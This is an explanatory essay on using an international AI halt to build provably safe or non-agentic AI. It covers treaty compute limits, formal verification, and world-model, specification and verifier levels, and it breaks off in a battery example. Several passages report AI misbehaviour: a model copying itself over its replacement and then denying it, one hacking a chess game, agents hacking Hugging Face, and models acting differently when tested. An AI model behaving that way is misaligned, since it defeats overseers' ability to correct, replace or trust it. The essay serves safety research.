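# Building provably safe or non-agentic AI during a halt in AI development

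## What a halt is, and the two kinds of AI it might be used to build

A halt in AI development is an agreement, binding on rival states and companies, to stop developing AI above some level of capability. People who want one mostly worry that developers might be unable to control superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of them would also use a halt to build a different kind of AI from the kind companies build now. One candidate is a system with a mathematical proof that it stays within set limits. The other is a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own.

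### What a halt would stop

Proposals for a halt tend to rely on limits on computing power, because inspectors can measure it more easily than the capability of a system that does not exist yet. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to report it and let inspectors watch. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.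 The draft would therefore prohibit repeating the training of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, because it took more than ten times the permitted number of operations.

Training on that scale takes specialised chips, which very few companies can make. NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The draft would use this bottleneck by requiring any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s (roughly $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) to move to a monitored site.

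Limits on training runs alone would not hold for long, because better algorithms and chips let a smaller run produce a stronger model. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, including work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across scattered computers, and on methods that would sharply cut the computing a general-purpose model needs. A related target is AI that does AI research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same job faster, capability could rise quickly with little human involvement. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. When world leaders met at the United Nations in September, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and research group, asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities and named this one in particular (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

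The draft treaty also bans superintelligence outright. That ban is the treaty's aim, and the rules on chips, training and research are meant to enforce it. A technical body under the treaty would test new models and adjust the thresholds as the field changed.

No such halt is in force in December 2026. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have made some agreements on AI, but so far none limits what anyone may train. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions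 that use AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced that agreement, also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the United Nations, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre recounts.

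In MIRI's sketch of how a treaty might come about, governments first make shared promises about the use of AI and set up lines of communication between officials, and only later limit training. The two governments have arguably taken something like the early steps. Companies cannot easily take the later steps for them, since a company that stops alone does not bind its rivals. Anthropic, a leading American developer, said in June that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop together, under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

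### How companies make today's models

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers train them in two stages. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner involved in both alternatives, describes these stages in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026).

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to imitate human writing. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A training program then adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log *p*(next fragment | text so far), which is large when the network gave the actual next fragment a low probability. Repeating this over a large share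 of everything people have digitised produces a system with encyclopaedic knowledge that can continue almost any text much as a person might.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results its outputs achieve. The network makes an attempt, with no correct continuation to copy, and a person or a program scores it. The training program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers reward models for reaching correct answers after a private "chain of thought", which is how models learn to reason at length. They also reward models for completing tasks that involve software tools or dealing with people, and for behaviour that human raters approve of or that other models predict the raters would approve of.

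Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards being an agent, an AI system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A non-agentic system, roughly speaking, answers or predicts without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. For example, a forecasting system can give the probability that a bakery will run out of flour by Friday. An agent with the job of keeping the bakery supplied will place orders, write to the mill and, if the mill is shut, look for another way to get flour. Customers will pay a good deal for that last ability, but it also causes concern, because the person who set the task did not choose the method the agent finds.

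### Goals nobody specified

Developers do not write a list of goals into a network. Whatever goals it has come out of training, and Bengio suggests several routes. Raters' approval is a vague target, and text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true, so models learn to flatter. Other goals are useful for almost any purpose. A system that stays switched on, learns about its surroundings and gains control over them will complete more of its tasks, so training for completed tasks can favour all of these even when nobody asked for them. Researchers call such stepping stones instrumental goals. (Bengio uses words like "seek" for how a system behaves and makes no claim that it is conscious.)

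Imitation also contributes, because the people who wrote the training text wanted to survive and get their way, and a network that reproduces their writing picks up those patterns before reinforcement learning begins. If this is right, leaving out reinforcement learning would not be enough to make a model safe. Developers would also have to change what the model learns from human text.

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described an experiment by Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model read in its input files that a new version would soon replace it. In its written reasoning, it planned to copy itself into the new version's place, and it then ran the command that did so. When the human trainer asked what had happened, the model said it did not know. In another case, which Bengio relates in *Introducing LawZero*, a model facing certain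 defeat at chess hacked the computer to win. These experiments show that models will do such things under some conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often models would do them in ordinary use. More recent evidence comes from outside controlled experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Bengio presents the causal story as a set of hypotheses, and parts of it may be wrong. The wider worry does not depend on the details, which seems to us a strength. If developers cannot list the goals that training has produced, they cannot directly check that those goals are harmless.

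### What a proof can add

Developers look for bad behaviour mostly by testing. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a research nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, points out that tests can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent. A proof sometimes can. For example, testing a million pairs of odd numbers would not establish that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because infinitely many pairs would remain untested. But every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so any two can be written as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even, so the claim holds for every pair.

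A formal proof spells out this kind of reasoning completely, as a list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement either is an axiom, meaning an accepted starting point, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. No step relies on a reader's judgement, so a computer can check the whole list.

Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. The checker goes through the proof once and compares each line with the rules, so its work grows roughly with the proof's length. Whoever looks for the proof has to choose each line, and with ten plausible moves at each step there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of fifty steps, most of which don't prove the statement. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a fair amount of trial and error by hand, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

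This gap means people could use a proof found by a huge, opaque AI system without having to trust that the system was honest, since a faulty proof would fail the check. They would have to trust only the checker, which can be a program small enough for experts to inspect line by line. A record of a proof that such a program can check is called a proof certificate.

A proof, however, establishes only the statement it proves, and that statement may leave something out. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the original items. An AI developer would have to specify what counts as harm in the physical world, which is much harder than specifying how to sort a list.

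### The two candidates

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI with a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others, sets out the idea. The guarantee would rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and would come with a proof certificate that others could audit. The paper outlines ways to make each component, the main technical obstacles and some possible solutions, but does not present a finished system. It also argues that AI safety needs an approach of this kind and that the main alternatives are inadequate. The approach is meant particularly for highly autonomous systems, so a guaranteed safe AI could well be an agent, provided that its effects stayed within the proved limits.

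The Scientist AI is a design for an honest, non-agentic predictor. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. At its launch, LawZero had just over 15 researchers and had received donations from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, among others (LawZero, 2025). Bengio compares AIs trained by current methods to actors, who learn to imitate or please people, and the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. It would treat what people write as evidence to be explained rather than simply believed, and would give the probability that a statement is true in light of other statements. It would keep no memory between questions. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Bengio also wants it to generate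 scientific hypotheses, and hopes eventually to build safe agents on top of it.

Bengio is thus a co-author of the first agenda and the leader of the second. Both are meant to make safety follow from how a system is built, whereas current practice relies heavily on finding and correcting faults. Guaranteed safe AI would limit what a system can do to the world, while the Scientist AI would be trained so that it never acquires goals.

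In the talk, Bengio thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop the growth of AI capability, and offered the Scientist AI as a way to work on AI's intentions while that growth went on, not as a project for a halt. If building it becomes the purpose of a halt, how long either system would take to build and whether anyone would use it once it was ready matter more than they would in a race.

The first matters because governments would have to keep the agreement in force until the work was done. MIRI's full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows for postponing superintelligence for a period that could last decades, and few governments plan that far ahead. The second matters because states and companies would compare the replacement with the ordinary advanced AI they had given up. If it were much slower, more expensive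 or less able, they would have a reason to return to ordinary AI development.

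## The argument that a halt needs a product

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the idea made little sense at the time because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Some researchers who work on mathematical guarantees would use the time to build a safer replacement that would be ready when the halt ends.

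Nobody seems to have set this argument out in full, but it comes down to five premises:

1. A halt is likely to be limited in time.
2. Improving present methods will not give enough assurance to end the halt.
3. Researchers can show in advance that some other design is safe.
4. They can finish that design before the halt ends.
5. The finished system would be useful enough that states would prefer it to breaking the agreement.

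If all five premises hold, people who want a halt should plan to use it to develop that design. If premise 1 is false, governments could keep the halt going, and if premise 2 is false, they could end it with better versions of today's models. Premises 3 to 5 depend on how the two candidate designs work, so assessing them requires the technical detail that follows. Premises 1 and 2 are about politics and present-day models, and some evidence already exists on both.

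### Who makes the argument

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, comes closest to making this argument. In an online discussion in August 2024, he said he had signed the 2023 letter and thought it had started a useful debate, but didn't think it had slowed AI development. He considered pauses unstable and expected one to add only a little time at best. He thought a pause would have lasting value only if people used that time, and he wanted them to use it to work out everything that provable safety requires.

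Others who favour both a halt and safer designs connect the two more loosely. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, last revised March 2025) asks governments to "close the Gates" to AI that acts autonomously, can do most kinds of task, and does them extremely well. Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue. For example, a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else, and the Go-playing system AlphaGo is superhuman at a single game.

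Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and describes them in the chapter *Engineering the future*. People would make the important decisions, and any system that acted on its own would need a guarantee limiting what it could do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that probability. Formal proof could provide some of these guarantees, for example that a human can always shut a program down. Aguirre says that programmers can write such proofs today only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and hopes that proof-finding AI will extend what they can prove. In the optional last stage, according to the Keep The Future Human website, humanity could decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

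Aguirre also thinks that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, though cures for some diseases would arrive later. If he is right, a halt would be worth having even if nobody ever built a provably safe superintelligence. He argues that people should wait until they can build superintelligence safely, because they could lose everything by rushing and would still get nearly all of its benefits by waiting.

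*A Narrow Path*, a policy plan published in 2024, puts a safe design later still. In its Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. In Phase 1, international bodies keep those controls from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. Scientists wait until Phase 2 to work on the foundations of advanced AI under human control, including safe-by-design engineering and ways to measure intelligence. The plan thus makes the product depend on a stable halt, whereas Omohundro thinks a halt has little long-term value unless it yields a product.

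Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Aguirre names him among the people who developed the idea of proving AI safe. But someone can support both a halt and provable safety without thinking that a halt is pointless without provable safety.

People are already building both candidates without waiting for a halt. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, invited proposals in April 2025 for a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI (ARIA, 2025). The programme aims to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and to show that a "gatekeeper" AI could identify and reduce the risks from other AI agents. Neither aim requires other developers to stop.

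Bengio has planned LawZero's work around not knowing how much time there is. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that he wanted an "anytime answer", a research programme that yields something usable whenever it has to stop. The first version would be a rough predictor that companies could add to their existing monitoring, even if it did not meet all the conditions for a mathematical guarantee. Later versions would meet more of them. Bengio also wants treaties, but the simplest one he describes would let countries keep developing advanced AI, provided they did so safely, shared its benefits and did not use it to dominate others. He expects governments to find regulation easier once someone has demonstrated a safe way to build capable AI, in which case the product would come before an agreement and help to bring it about.

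### How long a halt might last

A halt could end on a fixed date, which gives researchers a deadline, or collapse because somebody breaks it, perhaps without warning. Omohundro's worry about instability is mainly about collapse.

The worry is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would then fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Lower caps and limits on research could prevent this, but both get harder to enforce as the necessary hardware becomes more common. The agreement would also have to survive changes of government in every major country, while each country wondered whether the others were cheating.

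Arms control has a mixed record. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after signing it, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Neither is a close match for AI because, unlike AI, a bomb does not get much easier to build every year. Still, they suggest that binding agreements can last for decades, longer than Omohundro seems to have had in mind. The failure of the 2023 letter, which he cites, is fairly weak evidence about a treaty with inspectors, because the letter only asked companies to stop voluntarily.

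*A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft treaty both plan for a halt lasting decades. These are proposals rather than forecasts, but they show that serious advocates of a halt do not accept that it must be short.

Provable safety might also make a halt last longer, which complicates premise 1. Omohundro argues that agreements need hardware that nobody can break into and software that has been proved correct, because otherwise the parties cannot trust one another to carry them out. To show how far off this is, he pointed to voting machines, in which hackers were still finding weaknesses in 2024 after decades of security work. Aguirre similarly proposes that the United States run something like the Apollo programme for controllable systems, including security mechanisms built into AI chips and large-scale work on formal verification.

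None of this requires a new kind of AI. A chip that provably cannot be used in an unauthorised training run would be a much smaller achievement than a provably safe superintelligence, and might provide the time needed to build one. So premise 1 seems reasonable as a planning assumption, though not as a prediction. No government can promise that a halt will last 20 years, so a research programme that produces nothing useful until the twentieth year is risky.

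### Whether present methods could give enough assurance

Companies try to align their models, which means training them to have the goals and behaviour the developers intend. They also monitor the models and correct the faults they find. Bengio told Wiblin that this is a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. The most advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and then behave differently, so a correction may only appear to have worked. A small monitor may be too weak to catch a clever model, while a large one trained by the same methods may be no more honest than the model it monitors. As companies use AI to write the code for later models, a deceptive model could plant flaws that help those models escape control.

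Bengio objects that nobody can offer strong assurance that patching will succeed, though he does not say it is bound to fail. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

Wiblin replied with arithmetic that he thinks explains why most technical safety researchers work on patching. Suppose present practice carries a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing its most reckless parts would lower this to 10%. Those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, while replacing the patched systems with perfectly safe ones would remove only another 10. Bengio answered that the last step is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, but added that people should try all of these approaches, since they are compatible.

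Wiblin's calculation changes during a halt. Any reduction in risk is a gain in a race, because companies will build the dangerous systems anyway. During a halt nobody is building them, so a government that lifted it for patched systems would be accepting a 10% chance of disaster that it could have avoided, at least for as long as the halt held. But if the halt were about to collapse, the world would be back in a race, and the 40-point reduction in risk would matter most. Premises 1 and 2 therefore conflict to some extent. The shorter the halt, the stronger the case for spending it on patches, because an incomplete set of patches is still useful, which may not be true of an incomplete proof.

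Amodei is more hopeful about what a short delay could achieve. He argues that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models can do both, so researchers now have something real to study. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He calls his proposal pacing and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. As the head of a company that sells these models, Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his point about having better material to study seems right. His argument is also compatible with premise 2, since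 a method can greatly reduce a risk without making a government confident enough to lift a halt.

The best evidence about how much confidence present methods can give comes from an outside review of Anthropic, Amodei's company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Part of the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another part is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for this, but rates such misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely" on two of them. Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more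 than one line of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, examined this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public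 version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

This strongly supports premise 2 as far as today's methods go. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe now, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to end a halt, because ending it means allowing more capable models. In November, METR published a second review, this time with much more access to Anthropic's private data, on the risk that AI could speed up AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those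 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish alignment test scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considered most language models pretty well aligned in late 2025 but was still very worried about the future (evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

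Premise 2 is weaker as a prediction. During a halt, researchers could study the same models for years instead of moving to new ones every few months, and they might develop the measurements that Cotra finds missing. Part of Cotra's complaint is about secrecy, which companies could fix by publishing more of their evidence. How much further research would get depends on how hard the underlying problem is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if the problems are difficult but within its range, and rather grim if they go well beyond it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Nobody has shown which is true. The prediction also depends on how much assurance governments would demand before lifting a halt, and Bengio's limit of less than 1% would be hard for any method to meet.

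### Other uses for the time

Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 and still doubt that a new AI design is the best use of a halt. MIRI is sceptical that researchers could get any AI design ready for superintelligence in the time a halt is likely to provide. It has taken more interest in enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more capable people could solve the problem later. Enhanced people would presumably still have human motives, which no one knows how to give an AI reliably. But enhancement would be slow. If it worked by selecting or editing embryos, the first people to benefit would need about 20 years to grow up, and longer to become researchers. This plan needs a very durable halt, so premise 1 is at least as much of a problem for it as for a new AI design.

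Other people would use a halt to reform institutions. Competition leads companies and states to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and a safe design released into that competition would face the same pressures. Bengio accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that someone could remove the safeguards from a safe system, or use it to build a worldwide dictatorship, and that he now thinks extreme concentration of power is probably more likely than loss of control. These dangers seriously limit what any product could achieve. Aguirre suggests several reforms that could begin with existing technology, such as systems that trace where information came from, AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, and public ownership of part of the large AI companies. Governments could also give people a right to have a human reconsider important decisions made by a machine. These reforms need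 political agreement more than technical discoveries, though it isn't clear that a halt would make agreement easier to reach.

People could also still do a lot with existing AI during a halt. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that GPT-4-sized models could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Specialised systems need much less computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. That is far below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report.

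Governments could go further and aim a halt only at general systems and at AI that does AI research, leaving companies free to build powerful specialists in biology or materials science. Companies would still have a business, and so less reason to resist. Enforcement would be harder, because inspectors would have to examine what developers were training their models on as well as how much computing they used. Wider use of existing AI would lower the economic cost of a halt, and so might reduce the need for the product in premise 5. It would do less to reassure a state that feared a rival's secret military project.

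Finally, governments could leave the choice open. Some supporters of a halt think the decision about what to do afterwards can wait until the immediate danger has passed, and that the public should have a say in it. During a halt of several years, universities and smaller laboratories could catch up with the most capable permitted models, and many groups could try different approaches to safety. These groups would also have less to gain from an early restart than the companies that now lead the field. They would try the two design agendas among other approaches, so the halt's success would not have to depend on either one.

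This plan's weakness is that a safety method that works on the permitted models may fail on stronger ones. If a method has a one-in-four chance of failing with each new generation of models, its chance of still working after four generations is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Researchers could retest it on each generation, but only after building the stronger model. A sound proof about how a system is built could avoid this problem if its assumptions still held for the stronger system.

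## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to satisfy premise 3, that researchers can show in advance that some design is safe. They would prove an upper limit on the probability that a system causes a particular kind of harm. The proof would be about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so the limit would be guaranteed only if the world behaves like the model.

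Suppose an AI controller decides each hour how hard to run a large battery that stores electricity for a power grid. Running the battery hard earns more money but heats it, and an overheated battery can catch fire. The world model would give the probability of each change in temperature at each level of power. The safety specification might limit the battery's chance of going above 50°C during a day to at most 1 in 1,000. The verifier would have to show that the controller keeps to this limit in the model.

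### What counts as a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a system as guaranteed safe if these three components produce a quantitative guarantee for it, and sets a condition for each component. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

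The paper's appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what happens next. (If the modellers are unsure of the probabilities, it can return a set of possible ones.) The specification φ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is the combination ⟨π, *m*, φ, *V*⟩, provided that *V*(π, *m*) falls in a permitted range. If φ is the probability of breaking the safety rules, the condition becomes

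Pₘ(violation | π) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable probability. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author, gave one in a million as the sort of figure he had in mind for an AI that plans the running of power infrastructure, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview.

The definition doesn't restrict how developers make the policy. It could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as someone can prove the inequality for it. The condition on the world model is much harder to meet. Proving that the AI will keep to a temperature limit requires a model of heat, weather and fans, but proving that it will follow a general rule against harming people requires a model of everything the AI might do to anyone.

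The definition is also looser than the name suggests, because it allows estimates of the probability of harm that would become exact only with unlimited computing. At any given moment, such an estimate could be too low. A government deciding whether to lift a halt would have good reason to insist on a true upper bound on that probability.

### The scales of ambition

Researchers can build each component in more or less ambitious ways. The paper ranks the options for each component separately, by how much safety each option would provide if it worked, so level 3 for a world model does not correspond to level 3 for a verifier.

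| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
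| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
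| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A level 1 world model of the battery might be a neural network trained on years of temperature records. It could predict well on most days, but nobody could tell in advance where it would go wrong. At level 2, an AI generates many candidate causal models, which describe what affects what and how strongly, and people check that the AI gives enough weight to the models scientists already use. At level 3, battery engineers read and approve every equation. At level 4, someone also proves that the equations follow from the underlying physics without losing anything that matters. Engineers already write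 models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings.

One system can mix these levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a cruder one of the people around it. Modellers can also list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and require the verifier to show that the system is safe in each case. For the battery, they could assume only that household demand lies between zero and the capacity of the cables. This avoids the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, which would itself be a very general AI. However, the worst case may be so bad that no useful controller passes.

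The battery's temperature limit is a level 3 specification, as is a rule that a robot must not collide with anything. At level 2, a developer might write "do not give harmful advice" and let a language model decide what that covers, so the rule would be only as reliable as the model. Neural networks have a smaller role at level 4, where a formal rule could state exactly how a car must stop for a pedestrian while a trained network identifies pedestrians. Engineers can sometimes avoid needing that network by writing rules for the whole system. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but a rule that the car must keep its distance from every solid object is fairly easy to write.

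Broader specifications need a definition of harm. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, gives one possible form in the programme's founding thesis (Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*):

P(someone comes to harm, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing means that accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI. But the world model then has to describe two histories, one with the AI's actions and one without. The modellers would still have to define "harm" formally.

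The lower verifier levels are all forms of testing. At level 3, a program fills in a template with random details, such as the weather and the demand for power on a simulated day. At level 4, it also uses the results to choose the next test, so if one heatwave brings the battery close to its limit, the program tries slightly hotter ones. A level 6 search would eventually reach every input, but that could take impractically long. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked when the search stops. At level 9, the true probability of failure in the world model cannot be higher than the verifier's figure.

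According to the paper, strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Level 10 is useful but not essential, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof far too long for people to read.

### Why testing gives less assurance

In an ordinary evaluation, as Dalrymple describes it, a developer puts a finite list of questions to a model, samples its answers and releases it if few enough are unsafe. But users will ask other questions and build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can test. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing serious. This can uncover problems that a fixed list would miss, but a clean result shows only that these people found nothing serious in the time they had. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that users got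 around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

Dalrymple would prefer a statement about every situation in a defined family *I*, which can be infinite:

for every starting condition *C* in *I*, P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*

Testing can also produce a number, but the number depends on stronger assumptions. The 2024 paper concludes that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. That is a bit generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance (1/*e*) of covering a million miles without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.

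The bigger problem is that conditions may change. If human drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, they may start cutting in front of them, and the earlier miles would then be poor evidence of safety. An AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem.

Developers can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many safety cases are informal and depend on expert judgement at important steps. Anthropic's August risk report made an argument of this kind. A mathematical guarantee replaces some of these judgements with proof, but developers must still argue informally that the world model is accurate and that the specification covers the harms that matter. With a guarantee, critics can see exactly which assumptions they need to examine.

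Bridge building is an encouraging precedent. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to the 2024 paper, and better theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited because bridge engineers worked with fairly simple physics, and because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in the calculations meant to keep it safe.

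### Certificates, and a worked example

Calculating how likely a controller is to fail can take an enormous amount of computing, especially if it is a neural network running a machine with a vast number of possible states. A certificate can avoid most of this work. It is often a function that assigns each state a number, chosen so that a few inequalities are enough to prove the desired property. An AI can find the function by any method, including guesswork, because the checker only has to test the inequalities. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second version of the ARIA programme's thesis, gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example.

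A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles into a desired state. In a simple version, the function is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance *x* from its target every second. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*² then falls to a quarter of its value every second, because (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4. The machine must therefore approach its target from any starting point, and nobody has to simulate every possible path to know this.

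A barrier function shows that a system can never reach an unsafe state. In the simplest case, the function is zero or less in every permitted starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step the system takes can raise it from zero or less to above zero.

When chance is involved, a barrier function *B* gives each state a risk score. Suppose *B* is never negative, equals 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most *c* per step on average. Suppose also that the model treats unsafe states as permanent, so that even a brief failure counts. After *T* steps from a starting state *s*, the average score is at most *B*(*s*) + *cT*. The probability of having failed is no greater than the average score, so it is also at most *B*(*s*) + *cT*.

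The battery can show how this works, using invented numbers. Its temperature is Cool (below 30°C), Warm (30–40°C), Hot (40–50°C) or Over (above 50°C). The controller runs it at full power when it is Cool and at half power when it is Warm, and rests it when it is Hot. The world model gives these probabilities for the next hour:

| Now | Power | Cool next | Warm next | Hot next | Over next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
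| Cool | Full | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm | Half | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hot | None | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

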